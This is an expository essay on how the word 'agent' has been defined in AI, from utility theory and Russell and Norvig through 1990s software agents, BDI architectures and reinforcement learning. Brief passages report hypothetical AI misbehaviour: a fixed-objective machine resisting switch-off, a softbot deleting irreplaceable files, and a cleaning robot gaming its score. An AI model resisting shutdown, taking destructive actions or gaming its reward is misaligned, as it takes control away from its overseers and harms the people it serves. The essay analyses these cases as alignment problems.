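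Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between gambles. A rational chooser can compare any two gambles, and her preferences don't run in a circle. If she prefers a morning flight to an afternoon flight and an afternoon flight to no flight, then some gamble between the morning flight and no flight is exactly as good to her as the afternoon flight. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change her preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions chooses as if she had assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility. If no flight has a utility of 0 and the morning flight has a utility of 1, and she is indifferent between the afternoon flight and a gamble with a 60% chance of the morning flight and a 40% chance of no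 flight, then the afternoon flight has a utility of 0.6.

The theorem derives the numbers from the choices, so it doesn't show that the numbers are in the chooser's head. Russell and Norvig drew the same distinction for machines. The third edition states that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function, but points out that the reflex vacuum cleaner is rational without containing one. Some arguments about AI risk begin with a utility maximiser, and whoever makes them needs to specify whether the utility function is in the machine or only in an observer's description of it.

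According to the third edition's historical notes, rationality was a peripheral topic in AI until the mid-1980s. Jon Doyle predicted in 1983 that designing rational agents would become the field's core mission. In 1988 Eric Horvitz and his colleagues proposed expected utility as a foundation for AI, which requires the complete ranking of outcomes that Newell had refused to give his agent. Judea Pearl published a book the same year that gave researchers practical methods for reasoning with probabilities.

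### When there isn't time to be rational

It is often impossible to compute what a perfectly rational agent would do. Even the vacuum cleaner's agent function, written out as a table, would need more than 10⁶⁰² rows to cover every sequence of up to 1,000 percepts. Its one-line rule replaces the whole table, but most problems have no such shortcut. Russell and Norvig estimated in 1995 that a table for playing chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. In the second edition, they acknowledged that always doing the right thing is not feasible in complicated environments. They kept perfect rationality as a starting point for analysis and used the term *limited rationality* for acting appropriately when there is not enough time to do all the computation one might like.

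Russell had also worked on a different standard, *bounded optimality*, which he and Devika Subramanian set out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They argued that perfect rationality demands something no real machine can supply. Their alternative asks which program, of all those that can run on a given machine, achieves the highest expected score in a given class of environments. In symbols, for a machine H and environments D, the bounded-optimal program is

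l* = argmax over l in L(H) of V(l, H, D)

where L(H) is the set of programs that H can run and V is the expected score of running one of them there. The time a program spends thinking counts against it automatically, because the world keeps changing while it computes.

Suppose a flight-booking program compares every itinerary and finds the cheapest, at €95, but takes ten minutes. Half the time that seat has gone by then and the program pays €210, so it pays €152.50 on average. A cruder program buys the first fare it finds under €150 and pays €130 on average. If the computer can run only these two programs, and only price matters, the cruder one is bounded-optimal. It will sometimes buy a €145 ticket when a €95 one was available, which a perfectly rational agent would never do, but Russell and Subramanian's standard applies to the program as a whole, not to each purchase. On a faster computer,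 the first program might do better.

Bounded optimality gives engineers a standard that some real program can always meet, at least when the set of possible programs is finite. However, finding that program may be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines and illustrated the method with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. They also proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program on all sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

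### Clocks, calculators and the famous list

The definition of an agent covers many things that people wouldn't ordinarily call agents. Russell and Norvig addressed this in 1995, calling the notion "a tool for analyzing systems" and denying that it sorts everything in the world into things that are agents and things that aren't. Their example was a clock, which one can regard either as an object or as a very simple agent that perceives nothing and always moves its hands correctly. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock shows the wrong time, but it is still acting rationally because it cannot perceive the journey. In the third edition they used a pocket calculator. One could legitimately describe it as choosing to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that barely helps anyone understand calculators.

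Russell and Norvig placed AI at the end of this range where machines have substantial computing resources and face difficult decisions. In the 1995 chapter's historical notes, they credit Dennett and his intentional stance among their sources, and their caveat is closer to his early position than to Newell's. Two people can disagree about whether a clock is an agent without disagreeing about any fact.

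Many later writers attribute a more demanding definition to Russell and Norvig. Bent reports that their 1995 textbook required an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The date appears to be wrong, because the chapter that defines agents in the first edition has no such list. *Acting Rationally* (2019), an unsigned repost of what appears to be the 1995 introduction, says only that an agent is "just something that perceives and acts". Russell and Norvig added that this might be an unusual use of the word, but readers would get used to it.

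The list appears in the introduction to the second edition (2003), which gives attributes that people expect of computer agents and that distinguish them from mere "programs". The last item is "being capable of taking on another's goals". The wording "create and pursue goals", which Bent dates to 1995, first appeared in the third edition in 2009. Benthall and Clark (2025) write in *Validity Is What You Need* that the textbook's agents "take on goals", which is closer to the 2003 wording.

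The change in the last item matters because a program that takes on another's goals is at least partly an agent in the representative sense, like Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER, while a program that creates its own goals need not serve anyone. The list also fits awkwardly with the next chapter's caveat about clocks, since the list separates agents from other programs and the caveat denies that the concept does so. Bent bases a set of minimum requirements on the five characteristics, and these exclude purely reactive and stateless systems. They would disqualify the reflex vacuum cleaner, the textbook's own worked example of a rational agent.

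In their 1995 book, Russell and Norvig called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They noted that other people used the word for machines outside a human's immediate control, as in "autonomous land vehicle", and called their own sense stronger. A program that buys flight tickets all night by fixed rules, with nobody watching, is autonomous in the ordinary engineering sense but hardly at all in theirs.

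### Russell's case against the standard model

In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig called the approach of their earlier editions the *standard model*, in which people supply an objective and AI researchers build machines that achieve it. They argued that this was probably the wrong model in the long run. Their reason, according to *What is AI?* (2024), a set of reading notes on the book, was that the standard model assumes a fully specified objective. Chess has one because its rules define winning, but a designer who tries to write down everything that matters in a self-driving car is likely to leave something out. Russell and Norvig called the task of making the machine's objective agree with people's true preferences the *value alignment problem*.

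*Artificial Intelligence* covered the cleaning robot that games its score in a footnote in 1995 and a paragraph in 2009. In the 2020 edition, the first chapter gave the same problem as a reason to doubt the book's own framework. A forum post quoting that edition noted that Russell and Norvig now raised the problem themselves, whereas the third edition had mentioned existential risk mainly when surveying others' views.

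Russell had made the argument at greater length in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. He proposed instead a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It would be uncertain what those preferences are and would learn about them from what people do. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell predicted that this uncertainty would make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential".

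A calculation shows why uncertainty could have this effect. It follows the reasoning of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues. Suppose the flight program estimates a 60% chance that a ticket is worth €60 more to the traveller than it costs and a 40% chance that it is worth €70 less. Buying immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 70 = €8. If the program asks first, and she approves the purchase only if it benefits her, the expected value is 0.6 × 60 = €36. The program therefore does better by letting her stop it. If it were certain that the ticket was a good buy, it would gain nothing by asking, and if asking had even a small cost, it would buy the ticket without asking.

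The result depends on her judgement. If she answered at random, asking her would be worth only half of €8, or €4, and the program would do better to buy without asking. The program also has to interpret her behaviour correctly, which is difficult when people act against their own interests or when different people want different things.

Despite his criticism of the 1995 definition, Russell's new model keeps much of it. The machine still perceives, acts and chooses whatever has the highest expected value given its evidence. The difference is that the designer no longer writes down the objective in advance. It remains in other people's heads, and the machine can only estimate it. The flight program is then a rational agent judged by how well it serves the traveller, which is close to what "agent" already meant for a person who acts for someone else.

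## What did the software-agent and multi-agent researchers of the 1990s mean?

Russell and Norvig wanted a definition of "agent" broad enough to cover a clock, but other researchers of the 1990s used the word for particular kinds of software. One group built assistants to handle a person's mail, news and shopping, much as Licklider and Taylor had imagined OLIVER doing. Another group, which came out of distributed AI, built systems of programs that negotiated and cooperated with one another. An agent in one sense need not be an agent in the other, since a mail assistant can work without interacting with other programs and a program that negotiates over a power grid may have no individual user to serve.

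### Assistants that watch, plan and travel

Pattie Maes, who led the software agents group at the MIT Media Laboratory, objected to *direct manipulation*, the style of interface most personal computers used, in which a user clicks or drags things on the screen and sees the result at once. In a 1994 article quoted in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, she wrote that this style requires the user "to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events". She thought untrained users would not cope with future networks that way. According to the lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*, her alternative was "indirect management", in which the person and the program cooperate and both take the initiative.

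Such a program has to find out what its user wants. The agents on sale at the time followed rules that users wrote, and MIT News remarked in 1995 that these agents were only as smart as their users made them. Maes's group preferred programs that learned by watching the user. Their mail agent stored each message along with what the user had done with it. When a new message arrived, the agent compared it with the stored ones, giving some features more weight than others, and predicted the user's action from the most similar cases. It also calculated a confidence level for each prediction.

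The user controlled how much the agent did on its own by setting two thresholds for the agent's confidence. Above the "do-it" threshold the agent acted by itself, and below the "tell-me" threshold it made no suggestion. In between, it made a suggestion and waited. Suppose a user sets the thresholds at 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent bases its confidence on how often she has done the same thing before. If she has deleted 19 of the last 20 newsletters from an airline, its confidence is 0.95 and it deletes the next one. If she has deleted only 14, its confidence is 0.7 and it asks her first.

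Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington built an assistant that could plan, which they called a *softbot*, or software robot. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described its effectors as commands for sending mail and transferring files, and its sensors as the search services of the early internet. The user gave the softbot a goal, and it worked out which commands to issue and tried again when something failed. In Russell and Norvig's terms, it was a goal-based agent with the internet as its environment.

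In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni imagined telling a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, which it did by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed letting users state conditions that the planner must never disturb, and others that it may disturb only if it restores them afterwards. This helps only with conditions that somebody has thought to write down, a weakness Russell later found in fixed objectives too.

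General Magic, a company co-founded by former Apple engineers, sold software agents that could move between computers. Its language, Telescript, had "places", virtual locations on a network, and agents that travelled between them. An agent could stop partway through its program, move to another computer with its data and resume from the same point. A shopping agent could go to the shop's computer and compare prices there, instead of sending every question over a slow telephone line. Much like a human representative, who acts for a principal under a limited mandate, each agent had to carry the identity of the person or organisation it represented, which Telescript's designers called its *authority*, and a permit that limited how long it could run and what resources it could use.

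Even people who built assistants used the word for different kinds of program. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) compared some agents to a backseat driver who makes suggestions at every turn and others to a taxi driver. In *Autonomous Interface Agents*, Maes's colleague Henry Lieberman (1997) distinguished *interface agents*, which help someone operate a program, from *autonomous agents*, which act without the user's intervention while she is idle or busy with something else. He noted that people often lumped them together. His own program, Letizia, was both. It watched which web pages a person read and, while she was reading, followed the links ahead of her to look for others she might like.

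### Delegation or control

At two conferences in 1997, Maes defended her approach against Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Maes told the audience that she used "agent" for software that knows a user's habits, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things and adapts as the user's interests change. She chose the word to emphasise acting on someone's behalf, and compared her software to a travel agent who buys a ticket knowing the customer's preferences. She avoided "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent" because she thought they caused even more problems.

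Shneiderman wanted people to see everything and choose for themselves. He showed a display of about 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity, with sliders that removed unwanted films within a tenth of a second. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. His team first took some unexpected yellow lines for a bug, but the lines represented groups of teenagers from one county arrested on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to expect such a pattern.

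Maes answered that these were tidy databases used by professionals, whereas her users were untrained and faced a web that changed constantly and was too large to fit on a screen. She added that some jobs are not worth doing yourself even with perfect tools. She wouldn't repair her car's engine, for example, even if the car had a perfect interface for it. She accepted that delegating means giving up control over details, but insisted that users should be able to understand an agent and overrule it. She also limited her claim to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages.

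By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes agreed about most of the engineering. Shneiderman conceded that adaptive methods could be useful "below the table", under an interface that behaved predictably. Maes said the most successful agents were nearly invisible and that a good interface was still necessary. Shneiderman had shown only that visual displays can be very good, and neither of them offered a measured comparison of people doing the same task with and without an agent. He closed by pleading for studies of that kind.

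Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about how the word "agent" affects responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer for what programmers or operators have done. He complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. Maes said people should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software running on their behalf. According to Elon University, she had predicted two years earlier that people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something its user doesn't want.

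Shneiderman used an incident at one of the debates as an example. A colleague of Maes took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most were out of focus because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on a small area in the centre. Shneiderman held himself responsible for not explaining this, along with the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer, but not the camera. Maes's position fits the case less easily, because making the user responsible would put all the blame on the photographer.

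The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. He argued that an agent and an ordinary filter can be the same program, and that the difference is in the user's psychology. A person who believes the program is smart stops examining it, starts to think of it as a person and gradually limits herself to what it can represent. Lanier thought that if she could open and edit the program's profile of her, the word "autonomous" would no longer describe anything. In *My Problem with Agents*, he compared the way people limit themselves for agents to the way they already arrange their lives to suit the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. He also predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies", which would learn how agents work in order to attract them.

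Dennett had asked only whether treating a machine as if it had beliefs helps someone predict it. Lanier worried that the habit may change the person, who is much more adaptable than the machine, in ways that make the predictions come true. His worry is plausible for recommendations, but it doesn't support his claim that agents exist only in the imagination, because a program that spends its owner's money while she sleeps differs from one that waits for her to click, whatever she believes about either.

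### The weak notion and the strong one

Some of Maes's agents had to deal with other programs. In Kasbah, an online marketplace that her group had tested with 200 people, a student could create an agent to sell a second-hand CD. In Maes's example, the agent starts at $12, can go down to $9, has two months to find a buyer and should concede only near the end. One rule that does this sets the price on day *t* at 12 − 3(*t*/60)³ dollars. After 30 days the agent would still be asking $11.63, compared with $10.50 if it lowered the price steadily. Whether this rule is good depends on what the buyers' agents are doing, which is what multi-agent researchers studied.

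Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two British computer scientists, wrote the definition that this group quoted most often. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- *Autonomy*: it operates without direct intervention by people or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
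- *Social ability*: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent communication language.
- *Reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time.
- *Pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as reacting to events.

The flight program is autonomous if it buys a ticket without asking, reactive if it notices that a fare has dropped, and pro-active if it starts looking for flights because a meeting has appeared in the traveller's calendar. It has social ability if it can bargain with an airline's program. A program can have any of these four properties without acting on behalf of a principal.

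The strong notion adds that people conceive of the system, or build it, using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings used the phrase "either conceptualised or implemented", which covers two different situations. Anyone can describe the flight program as believing that the 6.15 is full, however its code works. To implement the belief, a programmer has to write code that stores it and code that uses it.

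Wooldridge later used a broader definition in his textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1999), where an agent needs only to be situated in an environment and able to act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Thermostats qualify, although they had failed the 1995 test of social ability, and so does xbiff, a small program that changed an icon when mail arrived. Wooldridge now required reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability only of *intelligent* agents.

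The chapter also explains what autonomy adds to an ordinary software object, which Hewitt's actors closely resemble. An object controls its own data, but once a programmer has made one of its operations public, other objects can run that operation at any time. An agent decides whether to carry out a request. Here, autonomy means being able to refuse another program's request, whereas Maes's users thought of it as not having to supervise the agent.

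### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known way to implement the strong notion came from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is a commitment, not just a strong desire. Someone may want both to go to Lisbon on Friday and to stay at home, but once she intends to go, she stops weighing the two and works out how to get there. She rules out plans that conflict with the trip, such as dinner at home that evening, and makes others that depend on it. People need such commitments because they don't have time to constantly reconsider everything.

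Russell and Subramanian dealt with limited time by looking for the best program a given machine can run. Bratman's theory suggested a design for such a program, and in 1988 he helped David Israel and Martha Pollack turn the theory into an outline for software. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, developed the approach into a family of logics and working systems. Programmers call the approach the *belief-desire-intention*, or BDI, architecture.

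Wooldridge's version of the design takes in a new percept p and goes through four operations, where B, D and I are the program's current sets of beliefs, desires and intentions:

B := brf(B, p)
D := options(B, I)
I := filter(B, D, I)
action := execute(I)

*brf* stands for "belief revision function". In the flight program, it replaces yesterday's fares with a new list. The *options* function then works out what the program could do, given its beliefs and what it already intends. If the program intends to get the traveller to Lisbon before noon, the options might be the 6.15 at €140, the 8.30 at €210 and a connection through Madrid. These count as the program's desires, though "desire" here means only a candidate for action.

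*Filter* determines which intentions the program commits to. It drops those that have become impossible or are no longer worth pursuing, keeps the others and adopts new ones only from among the options. If it adopts the 6.15, then on the next cycle *options* generates ways to carry out that narrower intention, such as paying by card or using a voucher, and *filter* selects one. The cycles continue until the program has an intention it can carry out directly, and *execute* sends the payment.

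Rao and Georgeff described a similar loop in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995). Events, such as a message or a failed payment, wait in a queue. The program finds plans that suit them, chooses among these plans, updates its intentions and acts. It then drops whatever it has achieved or now believes to be impossible. In practice, programmers wrote the plans beforehand and stored them in a library, so the program chose and combined existing plans and rarely invented new ones. An early system of this kind, Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's manoeuvring jets and, according to Wooldridge, was also used for air traffic management at Sydney airport.

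The designer of such a program must decide how often it should reconsider its plan. If the 6.15 sells out while the program is filling in the payment form, it should stop. But if it searches the whole market again after every keystroke, it may never buy anything. Wooldridge reports experiments in which David Kinny and Georgeff compared *bold* agents, which never stopped to reconsider, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered constantly. Bold agents did better in environments that changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time. Cautious agents usually did better when the environment changed quickly, because they noticed when a plan was doomed or a new opportunity had come up.

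A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and checking whether it still makes sense takes as long as one step. If each step carries a 1% chance that the plan becomes pointless, a program that checks after every step uses about 9.6 steps' worth of time on checking. One that never checks wastes only 0.4 steps on average by continuing after the plan has become pointless. If the chance is 30% at each step, checking takes about 3.2 steps' worth of time, while never checking wastes about 6.8.

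Rao and Georgeff also kept these attitudes distinct in their logic, so that an agent need not intend every consequence it believes its action will have. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe it will hurt without intending to be in pain. If the dentist finds a painless method, the patient still gets everything she intended. Their logic gave programmers a formal version of intention, the concept on which Davidson's standard for human agency depends.

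Labeling a data structure "beliefs" doesn't show that a BDI program has beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings justified mental vocabulary by appealing to Dennett, whose test is whether attributing beliefs to a system helps predict its behavior. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had mocked such labels in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He suggested that a programmer who has named a routine UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether it still seems to understand anything. The BDI loop does fairly well on McDermott's test. Even with meaningless labels, its stored commitments would still exclude some options and persist from one cycle to the next, so "intention" is the best justified of the three names.

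### Programs that make promises

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed programming agents directly in mental terms, such as belief and commitment, and called this *agent-oriented programming*. In AGENT0, his first such language, a programmer specifies an agent's capabilities, initial beliefs, initial commitments and rules for making new commitments. Wooldridge and Jennings explain that each rule has a condition on incoming messages, a condition on the agent's mental state and an action.

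An airline's booking agent might have a rule that if it receives a request to reserve a seat and believes one is free on that flight, it commits itself to making the reservation. AGENT0 allows only three types of message: a *request* for an action, an *unrequest* that withdraws the request, and an *inform* that passes on a fact. An inform message changes what the receiver believes, while the other two usually change its commitments. AGENT0's programs could not plan. Becky Thomas tried to fix this in 1993 with a successor called PLACA, but both languages remained prototypes.

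Shoham took the message types from speech act theory, in which J. L. Austin and John Searle had studied how people do things by speaking, such as promising and giving orders. Designers of general message languages did the same. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of research that the US Defense Department helped fund in the early 1990s. It separates a message's content from what the sender is doing by sending it. The flight program could ask an airline's program for a fare as follows.

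```
(ask-one :sender flight-program
         :receiver airline
         :language KIF
         :ontology air-fares
         :reply-with q1
         :content (fare LISBON 0615 ?price))
```

The first word marks the message as a question that needs only one answer. The content is a fact with a missing value, written in a logical language called KIF, and the *ontology* is the shared vocabulary that defines "fare". The airline's program replies with a *tell* message whose content is (fare LISBON 0615 140). The reply is labelled q1 so that the flight program can match it to the question. A program that can't interpret fares can still recognise the message as a question and pass it to a program that can.

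The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, produced a similar language, FIPA-ACL, and tried to specify more exactly what each type of message means. To *inform* another agent of something, the sender must believe it and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The purpose is for the receiver to believe it too. The airline's answer about the fare is a correct inform message only if its program believes that the price is €140.

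Nobody outside the airline can inspect what its program believes, and the program may have no beliefs in the BDI sense. Munindar Singh made this objection in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An airline that quotes €140 would then be committed to that fare, and anyone with a record of the messages could check whether it honored the commitment. Singh's proposal suits a market of strangers better because they can obtain the evidence it requires.

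### Transistors, translators and payroll programs

Researchers in both groups knew they had no agreed definition. Wooldridge and Jennings reported a remark by Carl Hewitt, who had built AI programs out of actors twenty years earlier. He said the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people in agent-based computing just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the disagreement did little harm while people were building useful things, but they warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term that anyone might misuse.

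A year earlier, Wooldridge and Jennings had shown in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* that a sensible definition can easily include too much. If an agent is anything that acts autonomously (without direct intervention) and rationally (maximising some measure of value), then a transistor, a simple electronic switch, is an agent. It switches without anyone's guidance, and one can always choose a measure that its behaviour maximises. They considered restricting the word to "high-level" systems that reason with symbols, but this would have excluded Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT, which did not reason this way and were among the most impressive of the time.

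Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, gave an example of how much such simple machines could do together. Vehicles collect rock samples on a distant planet where hills block messages between them. As Wooldridge describes the design, each vehicle follows a short list of rules in order of priority. It avoids obstacles, and when it carries a sample it follows a radio signal back to base, dropping two radioactive crumbs at each step. An empty vehicle that finds crumbs picks one up and follows the trail outwards, and one with nothing else to do wanders at random. Trails to rich sites grow stronger, while those to exhausted sites disappear. The vehicles cooperate almost perfectly in many situations, without beliefs, plans or language.

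Wooldridge and Jennings settled on a version of Dennett's test, under which an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. Shoham had pointed out that one can describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. But a mechanical description of the switch is simpler, so it fails the test for much the same reason as Dennett's lectern. The test has the awkward result that the same program could be an agent to its users but not to the engineer who wrote it, because the better she understands the program, the less she needs to mention its beliefs.

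In *Software Agents* (1994), Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel call a program a software agent if and only if it communicates correctly in an agent communication language. Their definition doesn't refer to minds at all. Wooldridge and Jennings quote their remark that agents "can be as simple as subroutines", although most are larger. An engineer could turn an old fare database into an agent by adding a translator that reads incoming messages and writes the replies. This test is easy to apply and useful to someone who has to connect many programs, but it makes agency depend on a shared standard, so Maes's mail assistant would not count as an agent if it communicated only with its user.

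Stan Franklin and Art Graesser of the University of Memphis compared definitions of "agent" in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996). They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. Under this definition, a payroll program isn't an agent, because its output doesn't normally change its later input and it stops after each run. A spelling checker run after a letter is finished isn't one either, but one that monitored typing and corrected mistakes as they occurred might be.

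Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy, which resembled a biologist's, divided autonomous agents into living things, robots and computational agents. Computational agents were either artificial life or software agents, and software agents included programs for particular tasks, characters in games and computer viruses. Every agent had to be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. Communication, learning, mobility and personality were optional. Franklin and Graesser accepted that thermostats met their definition of an agent.

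Applied to the same four systems, the definitions give different answers.

| System | Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion | Genesereth and Ketchpel | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has no social ability | No | Yes |
| Monthly payroll program | No | No | No |
| Fare database with a message translator | No, it never takes the initiative | Yes | No |
| Flight program that uses only airlines' websites | Doubtful, since it speaks no agent language | No | Yes |

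The flight program is the one most people would call an agent, but it passes only one test clearly. Much of the disagreement arose because the definitions had different purposes. Genesereth and Ketchpel wanted programs from different makers to work together, while Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from other software. A single definition could hardly have served both, but the researchers mostly wrote as if they were competing to define the same thing.

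### After the boom

Commercial expectations for agents were high. Wooldridge and Jennings cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. In a 1995 interview held by Elon University, Maes expected her mail agent to become a product within about two years.

The marketplace for General Magic's agents never developed. AT&T opened a network for them in 1994 and closed it in 1996, as the web offered shoppers an open alternative that didn't need travelling programs. General Magic shut down in 2002. Microsoft released Bob, a cartoon household with helpful characters, in 1995 and withdrew it in 1996. Etzioni and Weld's shopping assistant became a product called Jango, and the web portal Excite bought the company that made it in 1997. Etzioni later founded Farecast, which predicted whether air fares would rise or fall but left travellers to buy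 the tickets themselves.

Maes's company, Firefly, recommended music and films by finding people with similar tastes. It was originally called Agents, Inc., but Shneiderman told the 1997 audience that he had searched its website for "agents" and found only the old company name. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and closed the site the next year. Firefly's method, collaborative filtering, became standard in online shops, and mail programs now learn from their users how to sort messages. Companies kept the learning but mostly dropped the idea of software with authority to act for the user, so the technology succeeded best where a mistake did the user almost no harm.

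The multi-agent researchers kept the word "agent". Three of their meetings merged in 2002 into the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, whose members now complain that industry is repeating their work. FIPA's standards passed to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2005, and JADE, a free platform based on them, was popular in universities. Later researchers took up BDI programming through Jason, an interpreter for Rao's 1996 language AgentSpeak. Many in the field turned to auctions, voting and game theory, where an agent, as in economics, needs preferences and a strategy but no explicit beliefs or intentions.

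## What did reinforcement learning change?

Programmers of BDI agents wrote plans by hand and stored them in a library. In *reinforcement learning*, the programmer supplies a score instead of a plan, and the program learns how to behave by trial and error. The researchers who developed this approach in the 1980s cared little about delegation or beliefs and intentions, and at first they did not call their programs agents.

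### The loop

The standard description of reinforcement learning comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook (2018). Its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, uses "agent" for whatever learns and makes decisions, and "environment" for everything outside it. The two interact in steps. At step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's *state*, Sₜ, and selects an *action*, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a number, the *reward* Rₜ₊₁, along with a new state, and chooses again. In the basic theory, the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

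For the flight program, the state might be today's fare and the number of days left before the trip, and the actions might be to buy or to wait. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, when the fare is above €150, the program might have a 90% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of buying. Occasional purchases are useful during learning because the program can't find out what an action leads to without trying it.

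The agent's objective is to maximise the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the ticket is worth €200 to the traveller, today's fare is €160 and the program pays €2 a day for fare data. Buying now would earn a reward of 40. If the program instead waits twice and then buys at €140, its three rewards are −2, −2 and 60. With γ = 0.9, the return is

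G₀ = −2 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 60 = 44.8

so waiting beats buying. With γ = 0.5 the same three rewards add up to only 12, and the program should have bought at once. Since it can't know in advance what the fare will do, it tries to maximise the *expected* return.

It also has to learn which states are promising. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, explain a method called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state s. After moving from s to a new state s′ and receiving a reward R, it makes a small correction:

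V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the estimate for today's state is 30. The program waits, pays €2 and reaches a state with an estimate of 50. The reward plus the discounted new estimate is −2 + 0.9 × 50 = 43, which is 13 more than the old estimate. If the step size α is 0.1, the old estimate rises by 1.3, to 31.3. The program can make this correction every day without waiting for the purchase, and it doesn't need a theory of how airlines set prices. Over many trips, it can shift its policy towards actions that lead to states with higher estimates.

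### From "adaptive element" to "agent"

Engineers would call Sutton and Barto's agent a "controller", its environment a "plant" and its actions "control signals". Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they chose their own words so that more readers would understand them. They give no other reason, and replacing "agent" with "controller" throughout the chapter would not change any equations.

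Their early papers used different terms. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), a report for the US Air Force, described "components" and "adaptive elements" modelled on single neurons. They took the idea from Harry Klopf, who had proposed that each neuron pursues its own goal and that an animal's purposeful behaviour arises from them. Barto and Sutton called these goal-seeking parts "elements", although Minsky called even mindless parts "agents". The people they thanked included Oliver Selfridge, whom Kay credited with coining "agent".

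In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two adaptive elements to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and called the pair a "learning system". One element chose which way to push the cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track, so the other element learned to judge from moment to moment how well things were going. Sutton was still writing about "learning systems" in 1988. His paper with Christopher Watkins for a 1989 conference used "decision maker", or DM, for the thing that chooses. At a conference of control engineers, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) described the engineers' own task as manipulating the input of a dynamical system so that its behaviour meets a set of specifications.

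"Agent" spread through the field over the next few years. In their 1992 paper *Q-learning*, Watkins and Peter Dayan described the method as a simple way for agents to learn to act optimally. In 1996, a widely read survey by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore defined reinforcement learning as the problem facing an agent that must learn by trial and error. Sutton and Barto published the first edition of their textbook in 1998. In a later handbook article, *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto began his statement of the problem with "an agent interacting with its environment".

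Bent cites papers dated 1997 and 1998 to support the claim that the field widely adopted the term. One of these, Ming Tan's study of cooperating learners, first appeared in 1993, so the change was under way earlier than those dates suggest. The change coincided with the boom in software agents, which may have encouraged it, although Sutton and Barto's footnote doesn't mention the boom.

### Two ways to draw one robot

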